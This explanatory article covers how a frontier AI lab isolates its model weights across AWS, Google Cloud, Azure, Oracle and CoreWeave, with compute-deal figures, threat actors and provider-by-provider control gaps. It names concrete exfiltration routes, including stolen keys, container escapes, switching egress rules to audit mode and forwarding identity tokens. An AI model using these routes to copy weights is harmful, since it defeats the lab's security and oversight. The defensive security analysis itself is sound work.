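# Isolating model weights when a frontier AI lab uses several cloud providers

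## Why one lab's models run in several clouds

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from several cloud providers at once, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. Suppose such a lab answers its users from machines at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud and CoreWeave. Machines in all five companies' data centers must be able to read the same model file. The lab may have a short rule that only the programs that answer users and a few named engineers can read that file. But its engineers have to write the rule separately in each provider's policy language, and the five systems differ in what counts as an account, what an administrator can override and what goes into the logs. A serious mistake in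 any of the five can expose the file.

### What a thief would take

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To set them, a training program gives the model a piece of text or a task, scores the result, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next score, repeating this for weeks or months. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at a given moment, so that a hardware failure does not force the run to start over. In serving, also called inference, a group of chips loads the finished weights into memory and computes a reply to each request.

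Both jobs ordinarily need the weights in readable form on the machine that does the arithmetic. Encryption protects the file on disk, but the program has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them. The file is also small enough to carry off. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Anyone who has all the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and the lab cannot undo the loss. While a lab holds the only copies, it can still cut off access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customer access until the department lifted the restrictions (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). That worked because customers had only sent requests to the models and none of them had the weights. A lab cannot stop a thief from running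 a copy on private hardware, even by changing every password. The stolen copy also runs without the filters on the lab's servers, and the thief can retrain it to remove the refusals it learned in training. The copy loses value as newer models overtake it, but the lab cannot speed that up.

### Four terms from cloud computing

A *cloud organization* is a provider's top-level structure for governing everything one customer has: accounts at AWS, projects at Google Cloud, subscriptions at Azure, compartments at Oracle. A lab with five providers has at least five cloud organizations, and none has authority over the others.

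The *control plane* is the set of interfaces a customer uses to create machines and storage and to grant access to them. It is separate from the machines that do the computing, so an intruder with an administrator's login to the control plane may be able to grant access to the weights without logging in to a machine that holds them.

A *workload identity* identifies a running program, much as a login identifies a person. A serving program uses one to prove to the storage system that it may fetch the weights.

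A *guardrail policy* is a rule that the lab sets at the top of its cloud organization and that administrators lower down cannot override. One example is a ban on making any stored file public.

### Where Anthropic's models run

The fullest public record of these arrangements is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. By then the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic has so far spent little on things it owns. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (Global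 Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

The table below lists the main agreements. The minimums for the three large clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the figure for Anthropic Direct, the company's own data center program, comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

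| Supplier | Spending agreed | Chips and known use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs, for training and serving |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium, for training and serving |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft also sells Claude to its cloud customers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | NVIDIA GPUs, for serving at least |
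| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion in rent over a five-year lease | Leased chips in dedicated facilities |

The last column lists accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation. NVIDIA sells its GPUs to almost every provider, while Google designs the TPU and Amazon the Trainium. Anthropic has published more about Amazon than about its other suppliers. In April 2026 it described AWS as its primary training and cloud provider, and reported that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It also announced an agreement with Amazon that month for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The same month Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027.

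SpaceX is the least expected name on the list, since it develops the rival Grok models. The first widely published price, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), came from SpaceX's May prospectus. The lease had grown by the time Anthropic confirmed it in its S-1. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), quoted terms of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. In June, when the rate was $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX had put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. At least some of these machines serve users, since Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote of "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" (quoted in Techopedia).

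Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. After a cancellation notice, Anthropic would have about three months to move its work elsewhere and remove its weights from machines that a competitor might use next.

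Under Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and pays partners to house and run them. Global Data Center Hub named Fluidstack as one such partner and reported that the first facility opened in 2026. Converge Digest also listed CoreWeave as an Anthropic supplier.

Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. A rule that covered only the machines serving customers would miss the training runs and experiments, which also load weights and write checkpoints. According to Forlini, Anthropic has also built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips at which cloud. For the software to start serving jobs quickly, the weights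 presumably have to be in place already wherever it might send them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rented computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. CoreWeave is a GPU cloud, which mainly rents out accelerators, while a general cloud such as Azure also sells products such as databases and desktop software. OpenAI has also named AWS and Google Cloud as suppliers, according to *OpenAI's $122B push for AI infrastructure*, making up the five in the opening example.

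Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists OpenAI's contracts as of late 2025: more than $250 billion committed to Azure, 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle, $38 billion over seven years with AWS for NVIDIA machines, and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. By comparison, OpenAI was using 0.6 gigawatts in total at the end of 2024. Until October 2025, Microsoft controlled where OpenAI could run new workloads. A renegotiated agreement then let OpenAI split training and serving among Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and its own Stargate data center project, according to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*.

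OpenAI is also diversifying its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it has lined up 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 750 megawatts of Cerebras's very large processors in addition to NVIDIA's GPUs, and it plans 10 gigawatts of an accelerator it is designing with Broadcom.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is by contrast part of a company that owns an enormous fleet of machines, as Epoch AI pointed out. Google therefore owns both Gemini's weights and most of the hardware they run on. It still has to keep intruders and its own employees away from the weights, but it can mostly do so with one set of tools that it fully controls.

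### Why labs spread out

Labs use several clouds mainly because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its own needs, as Global Data Center Hub reported. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months before the machines are available, so if it forecasts too little, it has to take what it can get from whichever providers have machines available. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts, according to Rijo. IDC (2026), a market research firm, also attributed the SpaceX deal to scarcity, saying that the wider market for NVIDIA capacity could not fully meet the needs of the largest labs and that SpaceX had a bigger, more concentrated block to offer than GPU clouds such as CoreWeave. SiliconANGLE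 (2026) described a "drastic shortage" of capacity at OpenAI in January, when OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion worth from Cerebras.

A lab's choice of chip also largely determines its provider. A lab that wants Trainium has to go to Amazon, and one that wants TPUs goes mostly to Google. When Anthropic announced the Google and Broadcom deal, it wrote that using three kinds of chip let it match each job to the best hardware for it and made Claude more resilient for customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, stressed the lower cost of Amazon's own chips.

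Anthropic also receives money from its cloud providers. Zinner reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion that Anthropic unlocks by reaching milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic's funding therefore depends partly on taking more capacity from Amazon. The contracts are also hard to leave. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft however little it uses, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also drop any Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. If Anthropic came to distrust one of the three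 clouds, it could move its weights out but would still owe that provider the minimum payments.

The last reason is that many businesses prefer to buy AI through the cloud where they already have an account, billing and approved controls. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, and Google sells it through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. OpenAI can now also serve its models through AWS and Google Cloud, according to Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier*.

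In its two announcements of April 2026, Anthropic wrote about demand, performance and resilience, and did not give protecting the weights as a reason for adding capacity. Resilience here means staying available. If one supplier has an outage, another can carry the load. A second supplier does not help keep the weights secret, since it adds another place where somebody might read them.

### Who might want the weights

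Criminals want money, so they could demand a ransom for stolen weights, sell the weights, or run the model without the lab's filters for fraud and hacking. They tend to get in through stolen logins, unpatched software and storage left open by mistake, and a lab with five control planes gives them more places to try.

Insiders are people who already have some legitimate access, including a lab's researchers, engineers and contractors. Renting machines from cloud providers adds the staff of each provider and of the firms that run its buildings. How much these staff can reach depends on who has custody of the machines, meaning practical control over them.

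Rival companies have the clearest commercial motive to obtain a lab's weights, and a lab that rents computing capacity can hardly avoid dealing with them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II in May 2026 while renting capacity to Anthropic at the same site, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into its business, according to Forlini. Anthropic was referring to knowledge of its operations and computing needs, and did not accuse anyone of reading the weights. Rivals can also imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic reported that third parties have tried this,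 as Zhou noted. Isolating the weights does not prevent it.

States are the most capable of the four attackers. Anthropic describes model weights in its S-1 as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to Zhou. It also reported there that a hacking group with Chinese state support manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organizations, and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers were using Claude through Anthropic's own service, where the company could detect them. A state that had the weights could do the same work without Anthropic observing it. States can also spend years on one target and use the other attackers' methods by bribing an employee or buying stolen logins from criminals. Some may also be able to legally compel a provider within their borders to cooperate.

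## What separates the weights from everything else at each provider

How far a thief gets with a stolen login depends on the isolation boundaries between that login and the weights. An isolation boundary is a limit that an identity, a network connection or a piece of data cannot cross without an explicit grant. AWS accounts are one example, because AWS allows no access between them by default (AWS, 2025). A program in a lab's test account cannot read a file in its production account until somebody permits it.

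The boundary around the weights has four parts, and a provider can be strong on one and weak on another. Administrative controls determine who can change the settings, identity controls determine who can read the weights file, and network controls determine where the data can go. The fourth part is whether reads of the file are logged, since a log may be the only way the lab learns of a theft that the other controls failed to prevent.

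This section compares the five providers against a rule that a lab might want at all of them: only the serving program may read the weights file, nothing may copy it outside its environment, the provider logs every read, and no local administrator can change any of this. A local administrator is someone with full control of one account, project, subscription or compartment, but not the whole cloud organization. Much of the rule is ordinary advice. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices.

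### Who can change the settings

The ban on local changes matters most, because an administrator who can lift it can undo everything else.

An AWS organization has one management account and any number of member accounts below it. The lab's main guardrail is the service control policy, which limits what users and programs in the member accounts can do but grants no permissions. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the limit applies even to a member account's root user, the login that otherwise has unlimited power over the account. If a policy forbids changes to the weights bucket (a named container for stored files), the account's administrator cannot change the bucket, even after granting themselves every AWS permission.

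Service control policies do not apply to the management account or to "service-linked roles", which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. Someone who controls the management account can also turn off service control policies for the whole organization. This detaches all of them, and AWS does not reattach them when the customer turns the feature back on. A lab therefore has to keep the weights out of the management account and let very few people into it.

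Google Cloud puts projects inside folders and folders inside an organization. The lab can set policies at the organization level that project owners cannot lift. To guard against data theft, Google Cloud recommends a policy called domain restricted sharing, which limits sharing to identities from a particular organization. Google's network perimeter, VPC Service Controls, is also managed centrally by default. The lab can use "scoped policies" to delegate parts of it to folder or project administrators, but it should not do so for the weights.

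Azure groups subscriptions into management groups. When the lab assigns an Azure Policy rule to a management group, the rule applies to every subscription under it, and a subscription's owner cannot remove it. But Azure Policy mostly checks how resources are configured. For example, it can block the creation of a storage account that is open to the internet. It does not examine each request to read a file, so it cannot itself decide who may read the file.

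Oracle calls a customer's whole environment a tenancy and divides it into compartments. Until November 2025, its access system had only allow policies and refused whatever they did not mention, as Oracle explained when it introduced deny policies (*Deny Policies in IAM*, 2025). A lab could avoid granting access to the weights, but it could not write a policy that overrode someone else's grant. Deny policies can do this. They are off by default and cannot be turned off once enabled. According to Oracle's *Deny Policies*, members of the default administrators group are always exempt, so a badly written deny policy cannot lock everyone out. However, an administrator of a lower compartment who is free to write deny policies can shut out the administrators above. The setup process offers a default rule that prevents this by letting only the top administrators write them. A lab can also use policies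 like those in Oracle's *Security Policy Examples*, which stop other administrators from editing or deleting security policies.

CoreWeave has less hierarchy, with no layer of accounts between a lab's organization and its clusters (groups of machines under common management). Organization access policies and separate policies for individual buckets control access to files in CoreWeave's object storage. According to CoreWeave, anyone with the Object Storage Admin role, or equivalent permissions, can create, edit and delete the organization's policies. The first person in a new organization gets that role automatically. CoreWeave's standard Administrator policy also includes every available role, so a lab that gives it to its general administrators also makes them all storage administrators. The lab can limit how many people have these permissions, but it cannot stop those people from changing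 the organization's storage policies.

### Who can read the file

At AWS, service control policies are not enough to control who reads the weights, because they only limit the lab's own users and programs. If someone opens a bucket to an outside account, these policies do not stop that account from reading it. Resource control policies can, because they attach to the data instead of the reader. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* confirms that they apply to a bucket whether the request comes from inside or outside the organization. The lab can write one that refuses reads of the weights bucket to everybody except the serving program's role, which is AWS's form of workload identity. Even an administrator in the management account then cannot read a weights bucket in a member account without first changing the policy, which is a conspicuous step.

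However, the rule protects the weights only if the lab controls the role. A local administrator who can attach the role to their own machine can read the weights with the serving program's permissions. The lab needs a second policy that stops local administrators from changing the role or assigning it to anything else. The encryption key can also restrict access if the lab creates the key itself, since resource control policies do not cover the keys that AWS manages for its customers.

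Google's perimeter works independently of identity permissions and doesn't restrict access between programs inside it. If the lab draws one perimeter around all its projects, a research program can read the weights as soon as a project owner grants it permission. A perimeter around only the weights and the serving program works better, because requests from the rest of the lab then fail even if someone has granted access by mistake. The lab can also attach Google's deny policies to the whole organization to override local grants.

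On Azure, permission to read the weights depends on role assignments, and a subscription's owner can normally add more of them. Azure Policy can block new assignments that don't match a list. Each Azure storage account also comes with two access keys, and anyone who has either key can access all the account's data. Rules about identities don't protect against a stolen key unless the lab turns off key access, which Azure Policy can require.

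Oracle's policies use four levels of access: inspect, read, use and manage. Allowing a level also allows those below it, while denying a level also denies those above it. A ban on "manage", the highest level, therefore stops a group from deleting buckets but still lets it read them if another policy allows it. To block everything, the ban has to name "inspect", the lowest level. An engineer who translated AWS's "deny all storage actions" into Oracle's "deny manage" would leave the weights readable. Even a correct ban does not apply to the default administrators, whose full access comes from a policy that Oracle supplies with the tenancy and that nobody can change. The strictest rule available at Oracle therefore lets only the serving program and the default administrators read the weights.

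CoreWeave checks each request from a logged-in user or program against the organization's policy and then against the bucket's own policy, if there is one, and both must allow it. A policy can name a single program, so the lab can grant access only to the serving program. The storage administrator's role does not by itself include permission to read files, according to CoreWeave's April 2026 documentation, but a storage administrator can write a policy that grants it.

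Outsiders are a bigger problem because the lab's organization policy does not apply to people from other organizations or to requests made without a login. Only the bucket's own policy controls their access. They cannot access a bucket that has no policy, but one mistake in a bucket policy can make the weights public, and the lab has no organization-wide ban to prevent this. The lab can reduce the risk by letting almost no one edit bucket policies.

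### Where the data can go

The weights can leave in two ways. Someone can tell the storage service to copy them to a bucket elsewhere, or a program allowed to read them can send them out over an ordinary network connection. Cloud policies are better at stopping the first.

Google has the clearest tool for separating the weights from everything else, a service perimeter. A copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the same perimeter and fails if one is outside, and a machine inside cannot reach buckets outside. The perimeter also blocks requests made with a stolen login from an unapproved network. But it only governs Google's own services, and Google's documentation says it "doesn't block access to any third-party APIs or services on the internet". An intruder who has taken over a serving program could still use it to upload the weights to a private web server. The lab has to close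 that route with firewall rules, which it can also set for the whole organization. It also has to check that the perimeter is enforced, because a "dry run" mode logs forbidden requests but lets them through.

At AWS the lab builds the equivalent from several policies. Service control policies limit the networks from which the lab's identities can work, and resource control policies limit the networks from which anyone can reach its data. One of AWS's sample policies refuses all storage requests unless they come from the company's own internet addresses or from networks inside its organization, so someone who steals a password can't use it to read the weights from home. The policy doesn't control what a serving machine does with the weights after a legitimate read. To keep the machine from sending them out, its network must have no open route to the internet, and a service control policy can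 stop local administrators from adding one. The lab also has to restrict the network's connection to the storage service, or an intruder on the machine could log in to their own AWS account and copy the weights there.

Azure has a network security perimeter for its managed services, similar in purpose to Google's, and its storage accounts can block all traffic from the public internet. Machines again need separate firewall rules. At Oracle, a policy can require requests to come from an approved network. Oracle's *Managing Tenancy Users* recommends putting highly sensitive workloads in Maximum Security Zones, which are compartments where Oracle blocks certain risky configurations, such as public buckets.

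CoreWeave gives each cluster a virtual private cloud, a private network that serves as the cluster's network boundary. Programs in the cluster can use a default route to the public internet, so the lab has to restrict outgoing traffic itself, using network policies inside the cluster. A policy that blocks everything by default must still allow a range of CoreWeave's own addresses, or basic functions fail. To allow traffic only to certain named websites, the lab must first ask CoreWeave's support team to change a setting. CoreWeave says that applying the rule too early can break all name lookups in the cluster. The tool that displays network flows is also off until the lab asks for it. Anyone who can edit the cluster's configuration can suspend the outgoing rules by switching on an audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them.

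### Whether a read leaves a record

None of the five providers logs reads of stored files unless the customer asks for it, partly because a busy bucket can produce thousands of log entries in a short time.

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records administrative changes by default but not reads of individual files, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. To log those reads, the lab has to turn on "data events", which cost extra. It can turn them on for all its accounts at once from the management account. Users in member accounts can see the organization-wide log but cannot change or delete it. Each entry records who made the request and whether it came from another account. The lab can store the log in a central bucket that local administrators cannot access.

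Google disables data access logs by default, as the security company Trend Micro points out. If the lab enables them for the organization, a project cannot turn them off. Azure needs a diagnostic setting on each storage account, which Azure Policy can add automatically. At Oracle, an administrator must switch on read logging for each bucket, including every new one.

At CoreWeave, the lab cannot enable storage logging by itself. Audit logging is in limited availability, so the lab has to contact support. CoreWeave then creates a bucket for the logs, the lab grants CoreWeave permission to write to it, and CoreWeave finishes the setup. According to CoreWeave, turning on read logging for the whole organization affects only new buckets. If a bucket already held the weights, reads from it would not be logged until someone enabled logging for that bucket separately. The logs cover "authenticated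 access to data", so they may not include reads from a bucket left open to the public. CoreWeave also says that a storage policy can grant permission to disable logging.

All of these logs record when a program fetches the file from storage. Once the serving machine has loaded the weights into memory, another program on the same machine can read them from memory without adding a log entry.

### The five providers side by side

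The table shows how much of the rule a lab can express with each provider's features. It does not show labs' actual configurations, which no lab has published in detail. "From the top" means the lab can set the limit centrally and local administrators cannot override it.

| Provider | Administrative: who can change settings | Identity: who can read | Network: where data can go | Record: whether reads are logged |
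| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | From the top; management account exempt | From the top, including against outsiders | From the top for requests to storage; internet routes depend on local settings unless a policy freezes them | Off by default; from the top once on |
| Google Cloud | From the top | From the top against outsiders; inside the perimeter, local settings unless the lab adds a deny policy | From the top for Google's services; the internet needs separate firewall rules | Off by default; from the top once on |
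| Azure | From the top for configuration | Local role assignments, which central policy can limit | Local settings, which central policy can require | Off by default; central policy can add it |
| Oracle | Off by default; default administrators always exempt | Bans off by default; default administrators always exempt | Mostly local settings | Off by default, bucket by bucket |
| CoreWeave | Missing: storage administrators can rewrite every storage rule | Organization policy for the lab's own users and programs; missing for outsiders | Settings inside each cluster; route to the internet by default | Off by default; on request |

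AWS comes closest to letting the lab express the whole rule, though this takes several policies that have to work together. Google's controls are about as strong and make the network part easier. At Oracle and CoreWeave, the lab has to rely more on choosing its administrators well, and a second barrier is less likely to stop one administrator's mistake. This does not make either provider insecure, and a careful lab at CoreWeave may be safer than a careless one at AWS.

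### Why an account, a project and a compartment are not equal

AWS accounts, Google projects, Azure subscriptions and Oracle compartments organize a customer's resources in similar ways, but they are not equally strong as boundaries. Comparisons of cloud providers often treat them as equivalents.

An AWS account has its own users and roles, and they have no access to other accounts until someone grants it. A Google project, by contrast, inherits permissions from the levels above it. If an administrator gives an engineer read access to storage for the whole organization, the engineer can read storage in every project, including one created later for the weights. Azure subscriptions inherit permissions in a similar way, and they also share a directory, Microsoft's Entra ID, which holds the identities of all the company's users and programs. A global administrator of the directory can take control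 of access to every subscription attached to it, so a lab that wants separate top administrators for its weights on Azure needs a separate directory.

The Oracle compartment is the weakest boundary of the four. Oracle's *Identity and Access Management FAQ* describes the tenancy as "an isolated partition" and the compartment only as "a logical container" within it. The default administrators have full power in every compartment. A lab that wanted something as separate as an AWS account would need a second tenancy.

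CoreWeave also uses the word "organization", but its organization is more like a single AWS account than an AWS organization. According to CoreWeave, every user in it can log in to every cluster by default, and roles limit what each user can do there but cannot differ from one cluster to another. A lab can run its own login system for a particular cluster or ask support for a second organization. The policy names are confusing too. CoreWeave's organization access policies are the normal way to grant access, whereas AWS's service control policies never grant it. CoreWeave's "IAM Access Policies" sound as though they cover everything, but *IAM Access Policies* (2025) excludes file storage and permissions inside clusters, so a security team that reviewed only those policies would miss the rules that protect the weights.

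AWS is now testing its own "projects" with a limited number of customers, which adds to the confusion. AWS writes and manages the guardrail policies in these projects, and the customer cannot change them.

### Renting a whole machine

The policies above control access to stored files. On the machines that run the model, the separation from other customers works differently.

Cloud providers usually divide a physical server into virtual machines. Software called a hypervisor isolates each customer's virtual machine from the others and from the hardware. AI companies often rent the whole server without a hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal, so their programs get the machine's full speed. CoreWeave runs its clusters this way and promises that each machine in a cluster has only one customer. Since no other customers share the machine, nobody can attack the weights through a flaw in the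 hypervisor.

In place of a hypervisor, CoreWeave uses a data processing unit to keep the customer's machine off other customers' networks. This is a small separate computer on the server's network card, with its own processor and operating system. It handles the customer's private network and the route to the public internet, using rules that CoreWeave's Nimbus software programs onto it. An intruder who takes over the server's main operating system therefore cannot simply delete the rules. The protection depends on the card's own software, which is controlled by CoreWeave rather than the lab.

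The other concern with bare metal is that a previous customer, who had full control of the server, may have altered its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. Such a change can survive when the provider erases the disks. In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud and made a harmless change to the firmware of its management chip. They returned the server, rented the same one again and found the change still there. IBM responded by rewriting that firmware between customers.

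NVIDIA makes the network cards that CoreWeave uses, and advertises that the cards help providers hand over machines "clean to new tenants". CoreWeave's software checks the card's firmware, and also checks hardware and upgrades firmware over a machine's life. A lab has little way to verify these company descriptions from inside a rented server. It has the same problem when it gives a machine back, as Anthropic would at the end of its SpaceX lease.

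### Containers that share a host

Even a machine with a single customer may run many programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from the others. But all the containers on a host share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices, whereas each virtual machine has its own. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel or in the software that manages the containers can break out and take control of the host. Security researchers call this a container escape.

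GPU software can have such flaws too. Containers usually reach NVIDIA's chips through the company's Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported a critical flaw in the toolkit in 2024 and another in 2025, either of which could let a malicious container take over the host. NVIDIA has fixed both. Many GPU clouds use the toolkit, so one flaw can affect many of them at once. The danger is greatest where a provider runs different customers' containers on the same machine.

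At CoreWeave the containers on a machine should all belong to the same lab, so the realistic danger is one of the lab's own programs escaping its container. Researchers run a great deal of experimental code, some of it downloaded from the internet and some written by AI. If an experiment escapes its container on a host that also runs the serving program, it can read the weights from memory. It can also take over the serving program's workload identity and use it to fetch the weights from storage. The storage service would accept the request because it comes from the one identity the rule allows, and the log would show an ordinary read.

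The simplest defense is to reserve machines for serving and run nothing else on them, preferably in a separate cluster. This costs money, since experiments cannot use those machines when customer demand is low. CoreWeave also mentions Kata Containers, software that wraps each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker has to break out of the virtual machine too.

Independent ratings are of limited help in judging isolation. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a widely read comparison of GPU clouds, gives CoreWeave its top rating, Platinum. But the rating combines security with factors such as networking, reliability and price, and much of the praise for CoreWeave concerns how well it replaces broken machines and schedules repairs. A cloud could therefore score highly overall without unusually strong isolation. To learn how a provider separates containers, a lab would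 have to test it or read the reports of people who have.

### How equivalent rules drift apart

Even if a lab builds the rule as well as it can at all five providers, the five versions will diverge over time because the providers keep changing their features.

AWS introduced resource control policies in November 2024. At launch they covered five services, including file storage and encryption keys (AWS, 2024). In June 2025 AWS added two more, including the Elastic Container Registry, where customers keep packaged containers (AWS, 2025). Until then, a lab that had packed weights into its containers could not use the policies to protect the copies stored there. AWS's list has since grown to 25 services, but some are still missing. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, by the cloud security company Native, notes that Amazon's Bedrock service does not support the policies.

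Features can also differ between regions of the same cloud. Resource control policies reached AWS's regions in China only in June 2026, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs) are now available* (2026), 19 months after the original launch. For one of AWS's fastest kinds of storage, customers can turn on logging of individual file reads in other regions but not in the Chinese ones, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. An American lab is unlikely to keep weights in China, but it cannot assume that a policy it tested in one region works in all of them.

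CoreWeave is younger and has been changing faster. According to its *Changelog*, it introduced central access policies in November 2025, along with a way for programs to log in to storage without permanent passwords. In April 2026, CoreWeave's documentation described organization policies for storage as "automatically covering every resource, bucket, and user" and overriding the policies of individual buckets. At the end of September, CoreWeave still wrote that they "apply to every request". By 8 October, it wrote that they were not "a blanket control over every bucket" and listed exceptions for outsiders and for requests without a login. CoreWeave may have changed the system or only corrected the description. Either way, a lab that designed its organization policy from the April version could have wrongly expected it to stop a public read.

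Permissions can also grow without anyone at the lab making a decision. CoreWeave adds new roles to its default Administrator policy as it releases new products, and people with that policy get the new powers automatically. CoreWeave introduced default policies in June 2026 to "reduce policy drift", meaning that customers would no longer fall behind as the platform changed. These automatic updates are convenient for most customers, but they cause drift for a lab trying to keep a fixed list of what its administrators can do. In October 2026 CoreWeave also renamed its Access Token Admin role to Access Token User without changing what it does, so anyone auditing permissions by searching for "Admin" would no longer find it.

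A lab that set up its Oracle tenancy before November 2025 does not get the stronger protection of deny policies until a default administrator turns them on, and some labs may hesitate because they cannot turn them off again. Two Oracle tenancies can therefore follow different rules even though their written policies look the same.

The lab can check for these problems by putting a harmless dummy file under the same rule as the weights at each provider and regularly trying to steal it. It can try to read the file from an outside account, from another program in the same environment, and without logging in, and try to copy it to a bucket elsewhere. It can then confirm that each attempt failed and check the logs for the failures. This is more reliable than comparing the text of the policies, which would miss most of these problems because the text can stay the same while its effect changes.

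## How a workload in one cloud gets access to another

A lab that uses several clouds needs some of its programs in one cloud to have access to another. A serving program at AWS may have to fetch a model that the lab trained at Google Cloud, and the software that assigns jobs to chips has to start programs at every provider. No provider accepts another's workload identities by default, so the lab has to set up each connection itself.

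### Copying a key

The old method is to create an identity in the destination cloud, generate a permanent key for it, and copy the key to the program that needs it. The program signs its requests with the key, and the destination cloud checks the signature, but a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures. Unless the lab has added network restrictions, the key works from anywhere until someone disables it.

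Keys also tend to spread. Engineers paste them into configuration files and accidentally commit them to code repositories. Replacing a key means updating every program that uses it, so teams put it off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a security incident at a password manager company. In 21% of the cloud intrusions that Google's incident response teams handled in the second half of 2025, the intruder got in with stolen credentials of some kind.

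Backup systems make the problem worse. Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart (2025), in *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication*, point out that software which moves a service to a backup site needs very powerful credentials immediately. If those credentials are permanent keys, they stay at the backup site for years, mostly unused. A lab that keeps a second provider ready in case the first has an outage faces the same problem.

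### Exchanging a token

Identity federation removes the stored key. An administrator first tells the destination cloud which outside system to trust. After that, a program logs in like this:

1. The program asks its own cloud for a token. That cloud runs the machine, so it already knows which program is asking.
2. The cloud writes a short statement of the program's identity and signs it with a private key that the program never sees.
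3. The program sends this token to the destination cloud.
4. The destination downloads the first cloud's public keys from a known web address and checks the signature. It then compares the token's contents with a trust rule that the lab has written.
5. If everything matches, the destination maps the program to a local identity and returns a credential that expires soon, often within an hour. The program can then do whatever the lab has allowed that local identity to do.

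Most of these exchanges use the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, which calls the fields in a token claims. The *issuer* is the web address of the system that signed the token, the *subject* names the program, and the *audience* names the service the token is for. A token also has an expiry time.

The audience matters because anyone who holds a token can use it. Suppose a program uses a token to log in to a monitoring company's service. A dishonest employee of that company could forward the token to Google Cloud and pose as the program. Google Cloud will reject the token if it checks the audience, because the audience is the monitoring company and not Google Cloud.

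### From AWS to Google Cloud

Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* lists two ways for an AWS program to log in.

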